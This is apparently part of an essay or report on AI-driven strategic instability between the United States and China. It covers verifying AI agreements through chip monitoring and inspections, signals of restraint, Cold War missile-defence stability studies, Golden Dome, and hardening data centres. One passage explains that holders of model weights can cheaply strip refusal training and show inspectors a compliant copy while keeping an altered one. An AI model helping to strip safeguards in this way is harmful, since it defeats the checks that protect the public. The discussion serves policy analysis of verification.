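Governments treat each other's weapons as evidence of their intentions, so it would matter whether Beijing knows what the Americans are building even if China's submarines could survive any of it. In two of Jervis's four worlds, outsiders can tell offensive from defensive forces, so a peaceful state can show its aims by buying only forces that are useless for attack.

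Suppose Beijing thinks Washington is as likely to be aggressive as peaceful, and that a peaceful government would choose a defensive programme 90 per cent of the time and an aggressive one 30 per cent of the time, perhaps as a disguise. If Beijing can always recognise a defensive programme, seeing one lowers its estimate that Washington is aggressive from 50 per cent to 25. If its analysts misidentify programmes 40 per cent of the time, seeing one that looks defensive lowers the estimate only to 44 per cent, so choosing defence does very little to reassure Beijing.

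That credit for peaceful intentions is valuable because no defence is certain to last. A government can tolerate some doubt about whether its submarines are still hidden if it thinks its rival is peaceful, but it may act before it knows if it thinks its rival is hostile.

### Four hard cases

A tool that finds software flaws works the same way whoever uses it, so outsiders have to judge by what its owner does. A flaw loses most of its value to an attacker once people have installed a patch. An American company that quickly reports flaws in software the Chinese government uses is therefore giving up potential weapons. Chinese engineers can check that the reports are real, but they can't check whether the company reported everything it found. An intelligence agency, for example, could release 95 flaws out of 100 and keep the five most useful for attacks.

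A vaccine platform, the equipment and methods for making many different vaccines quickly, is at least as ambiguous. Vaynman and Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, point out that someone could design pathogens with an AI model made for drug discovery, and the laboratory would look no different from outside. The Soviet Union joined the treaty banning biological weapons in the 1970s and then hid much of a huge weapons programme inside a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Masks and air filters are easier to recognise as defensive, though a state that planned to release a pathogen would want them too.

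Hardened data centres seem much easier to recognise as defensive. Thick walls can't be used to attack anyone, and Mueller thinks that most measures to protect AI infrastructure add little offensive power that would make a rival insecure. But Beijing would worry about what the computers inside are for, and it can't tell that from the walls. Hiding the data centre would be worse, because a government can't reassure a rival about a project while concealing that it exists.

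The hardest case is a general AI model, which its owner can use to look for weaknesses in an American hospital's network one day and in a Chinese power grid the next. By contrast, a car factory that switches to making tanks needs new machinery, which gives other countries some warning. Vaynman and Volpe expect that AI could let armed forces convert some civilian systems to military use in hours rather than months.

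### Why some technologies are easier to inspect

Most technologies have both civilian and military uses, yet governments have managed to limit some of them. Vaynman and Volpe attribute the success or failure of such limits to two properties of the technology. The first is how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to look closely to catch cheating. The second is how deeply the technology is integrated into the economy and the armed forces. If it is widely used in both, close inspection exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement.

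| | **A few specialised uses** | **Uses throughout the economy or armed forces** |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian versions look different** | *Long-range missiles since the 1970s.* The superpowers agreed limits, at first without inspections. | *Warships.* The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 relied on each country's own intelligence. |
| **Military and civilian versions look alike** | *Nuclear technology.* States accepted intrusive inspections. | *Cyber weapons, drones and satellites.* Most attempts at agreement failed. |

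A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside to check which it is doing. But they learn little about the country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors to steal industrial secrets. They also recognised that inspections would let Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb, which would give the Soviet Union less reason to attack.

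Satellites show how hard it can be to tell defence from offence. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators wanted to include the American Space Shuttle, which the Americans considered civilian. The Americans had no good way to prove that it wasn't a weapon, and were unwilling to let Soviet inspectors examine systems that American armed forces and companies relied on.

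Vaynman and Volpe place AI, like satellites, in what they call the "dead zone" for arms control. To find out whether a model had a military purpose, an inspector might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how its owner uses it, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. They also expect AI to make other weapons harder to recognise. For example, a warship without a crew doesn't need cabins, so it could look like a cargo vessel.

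Governments can change how easy a technology is to recognise. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for its satellites and its long-range missiles. When the United States proposed a freeze on missiles in 1964, it wanted to inspect both kinds of site, and the Soviet Union refused. Over the following years both countries moved their missiles into underground silos to protect them, while space rockets grew larger and stayed on open pads. Spy satellites could then tell the two apart, so a defensive measure had made the weapons easier to identify.

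Vaynman and Volpe want to do the same for AI on purpose. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would require military AI to carry a digital watermark, run on separate hardware and reason in ways that people can follow. Countries outside the cartel would have to adopt these rules to get advanced military AI from its members.

A watermark would make honest governments easier to understand, but a cheat could leave it off. Vaynman and Volpe also acknowledge that such a regime can work only if a secret lead can't last long and being first to AGI doesn't bring a massive advantage. Under those conditions, nobody would have much reason for a first strike over AI even without the regime.

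Even if rivals can tell military systems from civilian ones, they may still be unable to tell offence from defence. A missile submarine is plainly military, but it stabilises the balance if its only use is to retaliate. A network of undersea sensors might threaten that submarine even if it belongs to a civilian research institute.

### What inspectors could check

Advanced chips are the easiest part of an AI project to track, because few companies can make them and a large project needs thousands. Big data centres are also hard to miss, since they use so much power.

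Checking what the chips are doing is harder. *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) compares two approaches. Inspectors could try to confirm that computers are running only finished models from an approved list, for example by repeating a random sample of the calculations. Or they could let training continue and check that it stays within agreed limits, which is arguably technically harder.

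Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are optimistic that governments can constrain the most advanced AI in ways that independent auditors can verify. But the verification tools aren't ready. The blogger David (in Somerville), in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres run again.

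Even with good verification tools, it would be very hard for a country to prove that it has no secret project. Suppose it owns a million advanced chips and inspectors can account for 98 per cent of them. The other 20,000 may have broken, or they may be in a secret data centre. As algorithms improve, developers need fewer chips to train a model of a given ability, so the missing 20,000 become more worrying every year.

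Inspectors would also need to know that nobody has altered a model since they tested it. A cryptographic fingerprint can prove that a file is identical to the one they tested, but not that every other copy is. Patell and Guest note that anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. A country could therefore show inspectors a model that refuses to help plan an attack while keeping an altered copy that would help.

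### Guarantees built into chips

Building monitoring into AI chips may be part of the solution. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, imagine an AI chip in a tamper-resistant casing with a second processor that monitors it. The second processor could confirm, for example, that a training run had stayed below an agreed size, without revealing anything else about it. It could also block forbidden calculations.

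China would be reluctant to trust a device that Americans had designed, and the reverse. One of Aarne and Petrie's suggestions is to use two security processors, one from each side, and lock the chip if their outputs differ. Inspectors would also watch the factories and take perhaps one finished device in every thousand apart. If someone slipped *n* compromised chips into production, and testing always revealed the tampering, the chance of catching at least one would be

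1 − 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>.

The test has about a 63 per cent chance of catching a state with 1,000 compromised chips, and over 99 per cent with 5,000. A state that needs thousands of compromised chips to train a forbidden model would probably get caught. But stealing a finished model from the protected system might take only one compromised chip, which the test would almost certainly miss.

A government could also claim to have lost some chips and send them to a secret data centre. If the chips only report what they have done, the government can withhold the reports. If they enforce the rules themselves, they still block forbidden work wherever they are. But a state that secretly found a way to disable enforcement could race ahead while everyone else's chips were still restricted. Aarne and Petrie think agreements that rely on reporting may be more stable, since either side could respond at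 once if the other stopped cooperating.

Their most direct answer to premise 4 is a drone whose AI would verifiably refuse to take part in attacks. They call this one of the most speculative ideas in their study. The rival would have to know that nobody could swap the drone's chip for an unrestricted one in wartime, and the two sides would have to agree on whether destroying a missile launcher on enemy soil counts as defence. Even a much simpler rule against military use is difficult, because a chip may not be able to distinguish dropping packages from dropping bombs.

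Leading and lagging states would also want different guarantees. The leader would rather promise not to threaten anyone's sovereignty, for example by leaving other countries' nuclear deterrents alone, and keep the other benefits of its lead. A lagging state would want to prevent a large lead from developing, because it may be too weak to insist on anything by the time someone invents an unforeseen weapon.

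### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the treaty needed inspections. Khrushchev offered three a year and the United States asked for seven. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

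Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers came from political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, not from scientists. Critics of a complete ban could always describe some way of cheating, such as muffling an explosion in a huge underground cavity, which was physically possible, though experts disagreed about how practical it was. Supporters could reply that cheating this way would be difficult and would risk detection, and scientific evidence could narrow the disagreement but not settle it.

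Daley applies this to an imagined agreement in which the United States and China must declare any training run above a certain size. Inspectors who check the declarations would also learn how quickly each country can bring its computers together and where its bottlenecks are. A government that fears this will restrict what inspectors see. The other country is then less sure that its rival isn't cheating, so the agreement's opponents there demand more access, which makes the fear of spying worse.

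Better AI could speed up this cycle, because the software that detects a forbidden training run can also work out secrets from harmless-looking data. Governments have to worry about what a rival will be able to infer in ten years from records the rival collects now.

One of Daley's remedies is "filterability", meaning that the monitoring system should separate the answer to the agreed question from everything else and let the inspected country check what left the building. He doesn't know whether this is possible against a determined state. His other main proposal is for experts to test possible ways of cheating before negotiations get close, so that politicians find it harder to invent new technical objections at the last minute. An international group of scientists did similar work on nuclear tests for two decades. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) also urges governments to prepare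 the technical work before an agreement looks likely, and warns against planning for the worst case.

That warning is sensible if a small violation of the agreement does little harm, but it is harder to follow if one hidden project might give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. Daley assumes that both countries value being warned of each other's progress more than they value secrecy, and he concedes that a leader who expected a lasting advantage would have little reason to take part.

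### Signals of restraint

Even if Beijing can't tell what American AI can do, it might come to believe that Washington won't use it to destroy or subjugate China. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could convince Beijing of this. Their strategy, which they call "restraint", allows the United States to develop AI that could overpower its rivals.

But an aggressive government would promise the same thing. Governments usually try to make promises believable by attaching a cost to them, and Patell and Guest discuss four kinds of cost.

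A *sunk cost* is one that a state pays now and cannot recover, whatever it does later. Suppose a Chinese preventive attack would do 20 units of harm to the United States, and dominating China would be worth 50 units to an aggressive American government but nothing to a restrained one. The restrained government would pay up to 20 to prevent the attack. The aggressive one would pay up to 70, because preventing the attack also preserves its chance to dominate. An aggressive government would therefore pay any sunk cost that a restrained one would, so the payment wouldn't show Beijing which kind of government it faced.

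*Instalment costs*, such as the upkeep of a military base abroad, are paid later but also don't depend on how the state behaves, so an aggressive government can copy them too.

A state *ties its hands* when it arranges to face a penalty only if it breaks its promise. It might make the promise publicly, so that voters and allies would punish it for lying. In the example, a penalty of at least 50 would keep even an aggressive government honest, and Beijing would not need to know which kind of government it faced. But American voters probably would not punish a president for breaking a promise to China if the United States gained by it, and a country that dominated the world could ignore foreign anger.

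A *reducible cost* is one that a state incurs in advance and recovers if it behaves as promised. For example, the United States could hand assets to a third party and lose them if it tried to dominate anyone. But if it got them back on a fixed date, it could wait until then and attack. Patell and Guest therefore suggest keeping many American AI chips in a country that the United States doesn't control. Americans could use them remotely for as long as they liked, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. To avoid losing the chips, the United States would have to overpower the host and its own rival at the same time.

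AI makes this harder in two ways. One is what Patell and Guest call the "power shift problem". The penalty has to deter the United States both today and after AI has transformed its economy and armed forces. If dominance became worth 500, a penalty of 50 would not deter it. They suggest that the deposit could grow with the economy, or consist of things that AI can't make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts.

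The other is the "type shift problem", the danger that a restrained government may later turn aggressive. If a rival would lose *c* from a preventive war and *V* from being dominated, it will accept a promise only while the chance of such a change is no greater than *c*/*V*. Suppose China would lose 30 from war and 100 from subjugation, so that the limit is 30 per cent. If Washington had a 5 per cent chance each year of turning aggressive for good, the cumulative chance would pass the limit in the seventh year.

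American institutions could reduce that chance a little. Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress more say over first strikes and covert action, and more information about secret weapons derived from AI. A 2014 bill required consultation only on combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. Similar wording could miss an attack by AI systems, which might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. New rules for AI weapons might also make Beijing suspect that such weapons were close.

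### Removing the option to dominate

A stronger promise, which Patell and Guest call a "foreclosure guarantee", would make domination impossible whoever governed in Washington. American developers might build only AI that lacks the abilities needed for domination, or that refuses to use them even when the government asks.

Nobody can yet make AI reliably refuse offensive work, and China would need proof that the known models were safe and that no others existed. That proof would also have to cover whatever the AI invented or helped to build. A model that refused to design weapons might still discover a material that made submarines easy to find, or help train a successor that refused nothing. Rules broad enough to prevent this could block much useful science.

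"Active shields", a concept Patell and Guest take from the engineer Eric Drexler, apply the same idea to weapons. These systems have built-in limits that prevent their use in a first strike. The nearest existing technology is the lock that stops anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorisation, though it restrains individuals and not the state that owns the weapon.

Active shields would reassure China only if it trusted that the United States couldn't remove their limits or secretly build weapons without such limits. The shields would also have to make up a large share of the American arsenal. And they would have to be hard to fool, because Americans might fake an attack to unlock them, while an enemy might hide a real attack to keep them locked.

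A simpler rule, that a weapon must switch itself off outside a certain area, would be easier to enforce because the weapon only has to detect its own location. But a missile that could never enter Chinese airspace couldn't retaliate against China, so this rule suits interceptors better than deterrent forces.

Even interceptors are not perfect active shields, because they could protect an aggressor from retaliation, as in the earlier example of missile defence. To prevent that, the system would have to identify who had started the war.

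Patell and Guest also consider a device that would automatically punish the United States for a first strike, for example by cutting the power to its military data centres. The stronger the punishment, the more an enemy would gain by triggering it with false evidence. They do not expect the US government to accept such a device at present.

### When reassurance can work

Patell and Guest think that if Beijing were certain that the United States would gain a decisive strategic advantage and that it wanted to use it, the United States would find it very difficult to make a believable promise. Doing so would take several kinds of measure at once, along with technical breakthroughs. But Beijing will probably have doubts, in which case a modest signal may be enough.

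Signals of restraint mainly affect the last of the three doubts described earlier, about whether the United States would use its advantage to threaten China's survival. Suppose Chinese leaders put the three probabilities at 80, 70 and 40 per cent. The combined chance of disaster would be 22 per cent, above the two-state model's threshold of about 15 per cent for an attack. If American measures lowered the last probability from 40 to 25 per cent, the chance of disaster would fall to 14 per cent. China would still distrust the United States but would no longer have enough reason to attack. If Beijing expected to catch up, the measures might not have to work for long.

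However, beliefs about a rival change slowly. Mueller warns that foreigners will usually find some action or remark that fits their existing suspicions, and will believe actions over words. A government that promised restraint while announcing a race for AI dominance would probably not shift its rival's belief from 40 per cent to 25.

An American might object that restraint gives up an advantage to a hostile power. Patell and Guest reply that restraint benefits America, because a war with China would be terrible even if the United States won. In their view, America would have to give up only the ability to destroy its rivals as independent countries. They add that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability at the expense of its ability to win a nuclear war.

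This reply is strongest for measures that require little sacrifice, such as consulting Congress. Keeping chips abroad or restricting what AI can invent would require much more. China might also use the threat of war to demand promises unrelated to its survival, and Patell and Guest leave open how to keep such demands reasonable.

The reply also depends on how much a government wants to dominate. The argument for restraint is least likely to persuade governments that value dominance highly, and these are the ones that most need restraining. If war counts as a loss of 20, a government that valued dominance at 5 would be better off giving up the option of pursuing it if the risk of war was above 20 per cent. A government that valued dominance at 50 would keep the option unless the risk was above 71 per cent.

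## Why a partial or unfinished defence can invite attack

Even if Beijing believed every American promise of restraint, it would have to decide what to do while the United States was still building its defences. Premise 5 is that this period is safe, but it may be dangerous even if the finished defence would keep the peace. A defence too weak to stop a full attack may still stop retaliation from a rival weakened by a first strike, which makes striking first more attractive. A rival may also prefer to attack before the defence is finished. The best evidence on both dangers comes from missile defence.

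### From the ABM Treaty to Star Wars

In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to defend their whole territories against long-range missiles. Each country could have two sites with up to 100 interceptors per site, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The Soviet Union kept its interceptors around Moscow. The United States put its interceptors beside a missile field in North Dakota and shut the site down in 1976, less than a year after completing it.

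Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general, had studied in 1964 how the United States could limit the damage from a nuclear attack. In his memoir *Thinking About America's Defense* (RAND, 2008), he writes that heavy spending on missile defence was financially and strategically counterproductive, and that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty reflected this. If one side built a national defence, the other could build more missiles to overwhelm it, but if neither did, they could begin to negotiate limits on the missiles.

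On 23 March 1983 President Reagan asked whether Americans could be safe without relying on the threat of retaliation. He announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on ways to shoot down missiles before they reached the United States or its allies. Many people expected it to put interceptors on satellites, so it became known as "Star Wars". Its supporters disliked that deterrence made American survival depend on Soviet leaders choosing not to attack.

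Reagan's arms-control adviser, Paul Nitze, then set conditions for deploying any such defence. According to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2010), it had to be feasible, survivable and "cost-effective at the margin". The last condition meant that adding defences had to cost less than adding the missiles needed to defeat them. If a new Soviet warhead cost $5 million and the interceptors to stop it cost $15 million, for example, Moscow could offset each addition to American defences for a third of the price.

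Survivability matters more for premise 5. Nitze warned that vulnerable defences would themselves be "tempting targets for a first strike", as Time reported. Satellites, for example, are vulnerable because they follow predictable orbits. If both countries relied on satellites that could destroy each other, each country would want to fire first in a crisis.

### How a small defence can reward a first strike

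Suppose each of two states has 1,000 nuclear warheads, and a first strike by either would destroy 90 per cent of the other's. Each also has a defence over its cities that can stop 100 warheads. If a state waits and its opponent fires all 1,000 at its cities, 900 get through. If the state strikes first, only 100 enemy warheads survive to retaliate, and its defence stops them all.

The attacker would need both the first strike and the defence. If it struck first without the defence, it would have to accept 100 nuclear explosions in its cities, which should deter almost any government. The defence would stop only a tenth of the weapons the other side could launch if a first strike had not already destroyed most of them.

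| Share of the other side's warheads destroyed by a first strike | Retaliation that hits an attacker with no defence | Retaliation that hits an attacker whose defence stops 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 0 |
| 50% | 500 | 400 |
| 10% | 900 | 800 |

If a first strike can destroy only 10 per cent of the other side's warheads, the defence changes little, because 800 warheads would ruin the attacker as surely as 900. The example leaves out the warheads the attacker would use in the strike, but including them would make a first strike only somewhat less attractive.

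A city defence that is harmless today could therefore become dangerous even if no one adds an interceptor. The two states might move from the bottom row of the table to the top if AI revealed the locations of submarines and mobile launchers, a danger that Pimpale discusses in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*.

Interceptors that protect missile bases have a very different effect. Suppose they save another 100 warheads from a first strike that would otherwise destroy 90 per cent. Then 200 warheads survive to retaliate, and nothing stops them from reaching the attacker's cities. Neither country's people are better protected, but both governments have less reason to strike first. A long-range interceptor at a missile base might also protect nearby cities, whereas hardened silos and submarines have the same effect on a first strike but cannot shoot down a retaliating missile.

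### RAND's studies of first-strike stability

In the 1980s Kent and his colleagues at RAND tried to measure how much each superpower would gain by striking first. RAND's *First-Strike Stability* sets out the method. It considers only the incentives that come from the forces themselves, leaving out panic and bad information. The cost of a nuclear war to one side is

C = D<sub>own</sub> + 0.3(1 − D<sub>other</sub>),

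where D<sub>own</sub> is the share of its own population, industry and other valued assets that it loses, and D<sub>other</sub> is the share the other side loses. Kent chose the weight of 0.3 because he assumed that each government cares more about protecting its own country than about damaging its enemy.

The calculation divides each side's cost of going first by its cost of going second, then multiplies the two ratios. A result of 1 means that neither side gains by going first, while a result near 0 means that at least one side gains a great deal.

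In the example above, suppose 100 warheads would destroy 20 per cent of what a country values and 800 or more would destroy 80 per cent. If a first strike destroys 90 per cent of the other side's forces and there are no defences, a country's loss is 0.26 if it goes first and 1.04 if it goes second, so the index is about 0.06. With the city defences, the loss is only 0.06 for going first and 1.10 for going second, and the index falls to 0.003. If a first strike destroys only 10 per cent of the other side's forces, the index is 1 with or without the defences.

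RAND's *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) found that cutting the number of weapons might even make a first strike more tempting, because the types of weapon and how each side deploys them matter more than the total. Sending submarines to sea in a crisis makes a first strike less tempting, even though it looks aggressive, because it leaves fewer submarines in port to destroy. The study also found that some cheating on arms agreements could help, if each side knew that the other had extra missiles but not where they were. Kent and his colleagues decided not to emphasise this finding.

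In *Strategic Defenses and the Transition to Assured Survival*, Kent and DeValk (1986) studied how two countries might get from no national defences to very good ones. They measured a defence by the number of warheads it could stop. A country had "assured survival" if it could stop every warhead the other side had, and "conditional survival" if it could stop only those the other side had left after the country struck first.

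Kent's memoir gives an example with invented but plausible forces. The United States has 5,000 missile warheads, 3,000 of them on submarines that nobody can find. The Soviet Union has 7,000, most of them on land, and has many more warheads that can destroy missile silos than the United States does. Each country's defence can stop 3,800 warheads.

| | American first strike | Soviet first strike |
|---|---|---|
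| Warheads fired at the other side's silos | 1,500 | 5,000 |
| Warheads that get past the other side's defence | 0 | 1,200 |
| Warheads left to retaliate | 7,000 | 3,800 |
| Retaliating warheads that get past the attacker's defence | 3,200 | 0 |

The two sides' defences are equal, but only the Soviet Union can escape retaliation by striking first. Even 3,000 warheads on invulnerable submarines don't prevent this, though without defences they would be more than enough to deter an attack. The example leaves out bombers, which missile defences can't stop. Kent thought the United States would have to rely heavily on its bombers during such a transition.

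Kent and DeValk concluded that a safe transition was possible if both the defences and the missiles could survive an attack. It was less likely if the defences were vulnerable, or if both sides kept adding weapons that could destroy silos but didn't protect their own silos. With the forces of the 1980s, the United States would also have needed to build defences at nearly twice the Soviet rate to avoid the dangerous zone.

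Kent and Thaler then calculated the index for many combinations of American and Soviet defences in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* (1990). They found that national defences generally made a first strike more tempting. Stability was good with no defences and fairly good with very strong defences on both sides. It was lower in between, in what Kent calls a "sinkhole", where American defences could stop about 4,000 to 6,000 warheads and Soviet defences about 2,000 to 5,000. A low level of defence might stop an accidental launch or an attack by a smaller country without reducing stability, but the first phase planned for SDI seemed to exceed that level.

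When Kent showed this chart to a senior SDI official, the official pointed to a spot near the middle, where stability was lowest, and said, "This is where we want to be."

The index also gave a good score when only one side had strong defences. Whichever side struck first, the defended country would be safe and the other ruined, so neither had much to gain by striking first. A decisive strategic advantage in AI could be stable in the same sense, but the weaker country would have a strong reason to act before the advantage was complete.

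These results depend on assumptions about damage and on defences that work exactly as planned. A real Soviet leader would have been reckless to risk the country on an untested system stopping 3,800 warheads. But if that leader thought an American attack was about to begin anyway, even an unreliable defence might have made striking first seem better.

### The case for a managed transition

Charles Glaser's *Why Even Good Defenses May Be Bad* (1984) gives several reasons to doubt that the superpowers would be safer if both had perfect defences. A perfect defence might not stay perfect, and the first country to find a way through could threaten the other with destruction while remaining safe itself. The ability to deliver 50 more warheads hardly matters when each side can already deliver 3,000, but it would matter enormously if neither could deliver any. Both would therefore race to find a way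 through. Glaser also thought that perfect missile defences could make conventional wars between the superpowers more likely, and that a country could still smuggle bombs across a border.

Kent and DeValk were more optimistic about very good defences on both sides, which they thought could prevent a first strike and an arms race. Much depends on how quickly a country could recover from a breakthrough by its rival. Glaser's worry seems especially serious for AI, because a system that finds one way through a defence might find several before anyone repairs the first.

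Supporters of SDI disputed that the transition to a full defence had to be dangerous. Payne (2021) describes a Cold War "stability paradigm" that treated vulnerability to retaliation as stabilising and missile defence as destabilising. A common reply to this view is that even a partial defence makes an attacker less certain of success. This argument is good when the defence protects missiles, but a defence of cities also reduces the retaliation its owner has to fear.

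The Heritage Foundation's *A Timetable for Deploying A Strategic Defense* offered a more careful plan. The superpowers would negotiate gradual cuts in the missiles best suited to a first strike, strengthen the bombers and cruise missiles they would use to retaliate, and add defences in phases. This could also work in the warhead example. If the share of warheads that a first strike can destroy falls from 90 to 10 per cent before either side builds a city defence, they avoid the top row of the table.

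Nitze also wanted the superpowers to manage the change together. *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter of the Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior*, recounts that some of his colleagues suspected he meant to trade SDI away for an arms agreement. The Soviet Union wasn't interested in a joint transition, and it would have been hard to persuade Moscow that fairness required American defences to grow twice as fast as its own. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev came close to agreeing on enormous cuts in nuclear weapons, but failed because Gorbachev wanted to confine SDI to the laboratory.

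The United States ended SDI in 1993 without deploying a national defence, so nobody found out whether a partial one would have invited attack. The Soviet Union did not attack to stop the programme, which is mildly reassuring, but SDI never came close to threatening the Soviet ability to retaliate.

### Golden Dome

The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger missile defence, now called Golden Dome, to protect the country against attack by any adversary, including Russia and China. The plan includes interceptors on land, at sea and in space. Lamb and Grego (2026) point out in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* that the order also calls for ways to defeat missiles before launch. A rival would struggle to tell that ability from preparation for a first strike.

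The programme's immediate aims are narrower. General Michael Guetlein, who runs it, said in September 2026 that it would give priority to defending against attacks by "rogue" states and surprise attacks on American leaders, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The first stage, due in 2028, would link existing systems, and the second, due in 2035, would add new technologies such as directed-energy weapons. Twelve contractors have passed initial ground tests for space-based interceptors, and flight tests should begin in 2027.

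The first stage might stay within the low level of defence that Kent and Thaler thought could be harmless, but rivals also have to prepare for what might come later. Lamb and Grego see no prospect of an effective defence against long-range missiles in the foreseeable future, yet they think trying to build one will make Russia and China build more weapons. Brookings' *The right dome for America* (2026) likewise warns of an arms race without the promised protection.

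It is also hard to tell how large Golden Dome will be. Guetlein estimates it will cost $185 billion over ten years, while the Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that would carry out the whole order. The Pentagon has refused to brief the budget office on the actual design. If even that office can't find out what the Pentagon is building, Chinese planners will probably prepare for the larger version.

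Congress may not pay for either. *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that Senate appropriators cut the $17 billion request in a draft bill in November 2026. The programme's deputy director said work was continuing with money the government had already committed (DefenseScoop, 2026, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*). The United States could end up with only a small defence after its rivals have armed themselves against a large one.

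Russia could respond quickly by adding warheads to its existing missiles, because the limits in New START, the last treaty restricting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, ended in February 2026. Lamb and Grego also expect rivals to develop weapons that avoid the defences or attack the defences' satellites. In 2018 President Putin presented several new delivery systems as a direct response to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty.

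Costlow (2021) disputes that the withdrawal caused an arms race, because Russia did not increase its missile and warhead numbers after 2000. This is a good objection to the claim that defences always lead to larger arsenals. However, Russia was replacing old Soviet missiles on a limited budget, and new kinds of weapon can defeat a defence without an increase in numbers.

China has been expanding its arsenal, but Golden Dome can't be the original reason, since satellite images showed hundreds of new Chinese missile silos in 2021, before Golden Dome was announced. A small defence still matters more to China than to Russia, which has more warheads. Suppose China has 600 warheads and fears that an American first strike could destroy 95 per cent of them. Only 30 would survive, and a defence that could stop 30 would remove China's ability to retaliate. China could restore that ability by building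 more warheads or by making the existing ones harder to destroy.

So far, rivals have responded to unfinished missile defences by building new weapons rather than attacking. Attacking a nuclear power to stop it from building interceptors would probably bring about the disaster the attacker feared.

### Hardening data centres

Suppose the United States announces that it will harden its AI data centres against attack. A rival has a 0.5 chance of stopping the American project by force today but would have only a 0.15 chance once the work was done. In the two-state model, the test value is

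0.5 − 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.365.

This is far above the threshold of 0.105, so the rival attacks now. If nobody had planned hardening and the rival expected its chance to stay at 0.5, the value would have been 0.05 and the rival would have waited. Once the hardening is finished, the rival's chance is 0.15 both now and later and the value is only 0.015, so the rival has a reason to attack only while the hardening is planned but unfinished.

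The model exaggerates this danger if an attack might lead to nuclear war. The rival would wait if it stood to lose at least 0.4 per period from war, as in the earlier example with nuclear retaliation. But it might expect to lose far less from launching a cyberattack on a cooling system. Hardening would also make less difference if the rival already expected American AI to overpower it, because the rival would then have a strong reason to attack anyway.

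The leader can reduce the danger by changing how fast it hardens its defences. The rival never attacks if its chance of success falls from 0.5 to 0.15 in equal steps over six periods and the leader compensates it along the way. If the same fall takes five periods, the steps are just large enough to cause an attack. Very fast hardening is also safe if the leader finishes before the rival can prepare. The worst approach is to announce a large change long before it takes effect.

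A company can fix a known software flaw or store a backup copy of a model at another site within days, though each copy must also be guarded against theft. Moving a data centre underground takes years and is hard to conceal. A government could therefore make the quick improvements first, then spread the visible construction over a longer period. It would still have to keep providing the compensation, and a rival might doubt that it would.

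Another remedy is for both sides to harden their data centres at the same time, which would reassure each that the other could not easily sabotage its project. But this can help one side more than the other, as RAND's example shows. If China were far behind, protecting its data centres would help it keep working on AI but would not protect it from a superior American system.

The leader could also share its defences. Reagan offered to share SDI technology, but Gorbachev found this hard to believe when the United States would not even sell the Soviet Union dairy equipment. Sharing ways to detect intruders or secure model weights would be easier, since it need not reveal how the models work. But the rival would still learn something about defences it might one day want to defeat.

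The most promising remedy is to protect the rival's deterrent before hardening the leader's AI project. In the two-state model, the rival stays at peace if its later chance of winning is at least about 0.44. Submarines and command links that American AI could not disable might preserve enough of China's bargaining power, even after China could no longer sabotage American data centres. The United States could help by accepting Chinese efforts to make those forces harder to find, and by not developing systems to track them.

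Governments have found it hard to accept that making a rival's forces less vulnerable can be beneficial. Around 1985 an American interagency group criticised an arms-control proposal by Kent because it "allowed, and even encouraged" the Soviet Union to make its nuclear forces less vulnerable. Kent considered this an advantage, and the group removed the criticism only after he protested vigorously.

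## Strategies of dominance and sabotage

A government that doesn't want to make its rival safer can try to get so far ahead that the rival can no longer hurt it, or it can stop the rival from ever getting ahead. Nobody knows whether today's submarines and command links would survive weapons that a superintelligence might invent, and either policy might solve this problem, which defence leaves open.

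### The case for winning the race

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI. The fullest argument for such a project had appeared that June in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He expects AI to automate AI research and compress many years of progress into one, so a country that reached that point a year before its rival might soon have weapons decades more advanced. He compares this with the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with better technology decisively defeated one of the world's largest armies and lost only a few hundred soldiers.

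If China developed transformative AI first, Americans would have to rely on Beijing's promises, which would probably not be credible because of the commitment problem. So even an American government with no wish to dominate anyone has a reason to race.

A large lead might also make AI safer. Suppose developers need six months to test and repair a dangerous model before they use it to build the next one. A country with an 18-month lead can take the six months and still be a year ahead, while a country with a two-month lead would end up four months behind. People who worry about AI escaping human control may therefore prefer a race with a clear leader to a close one.

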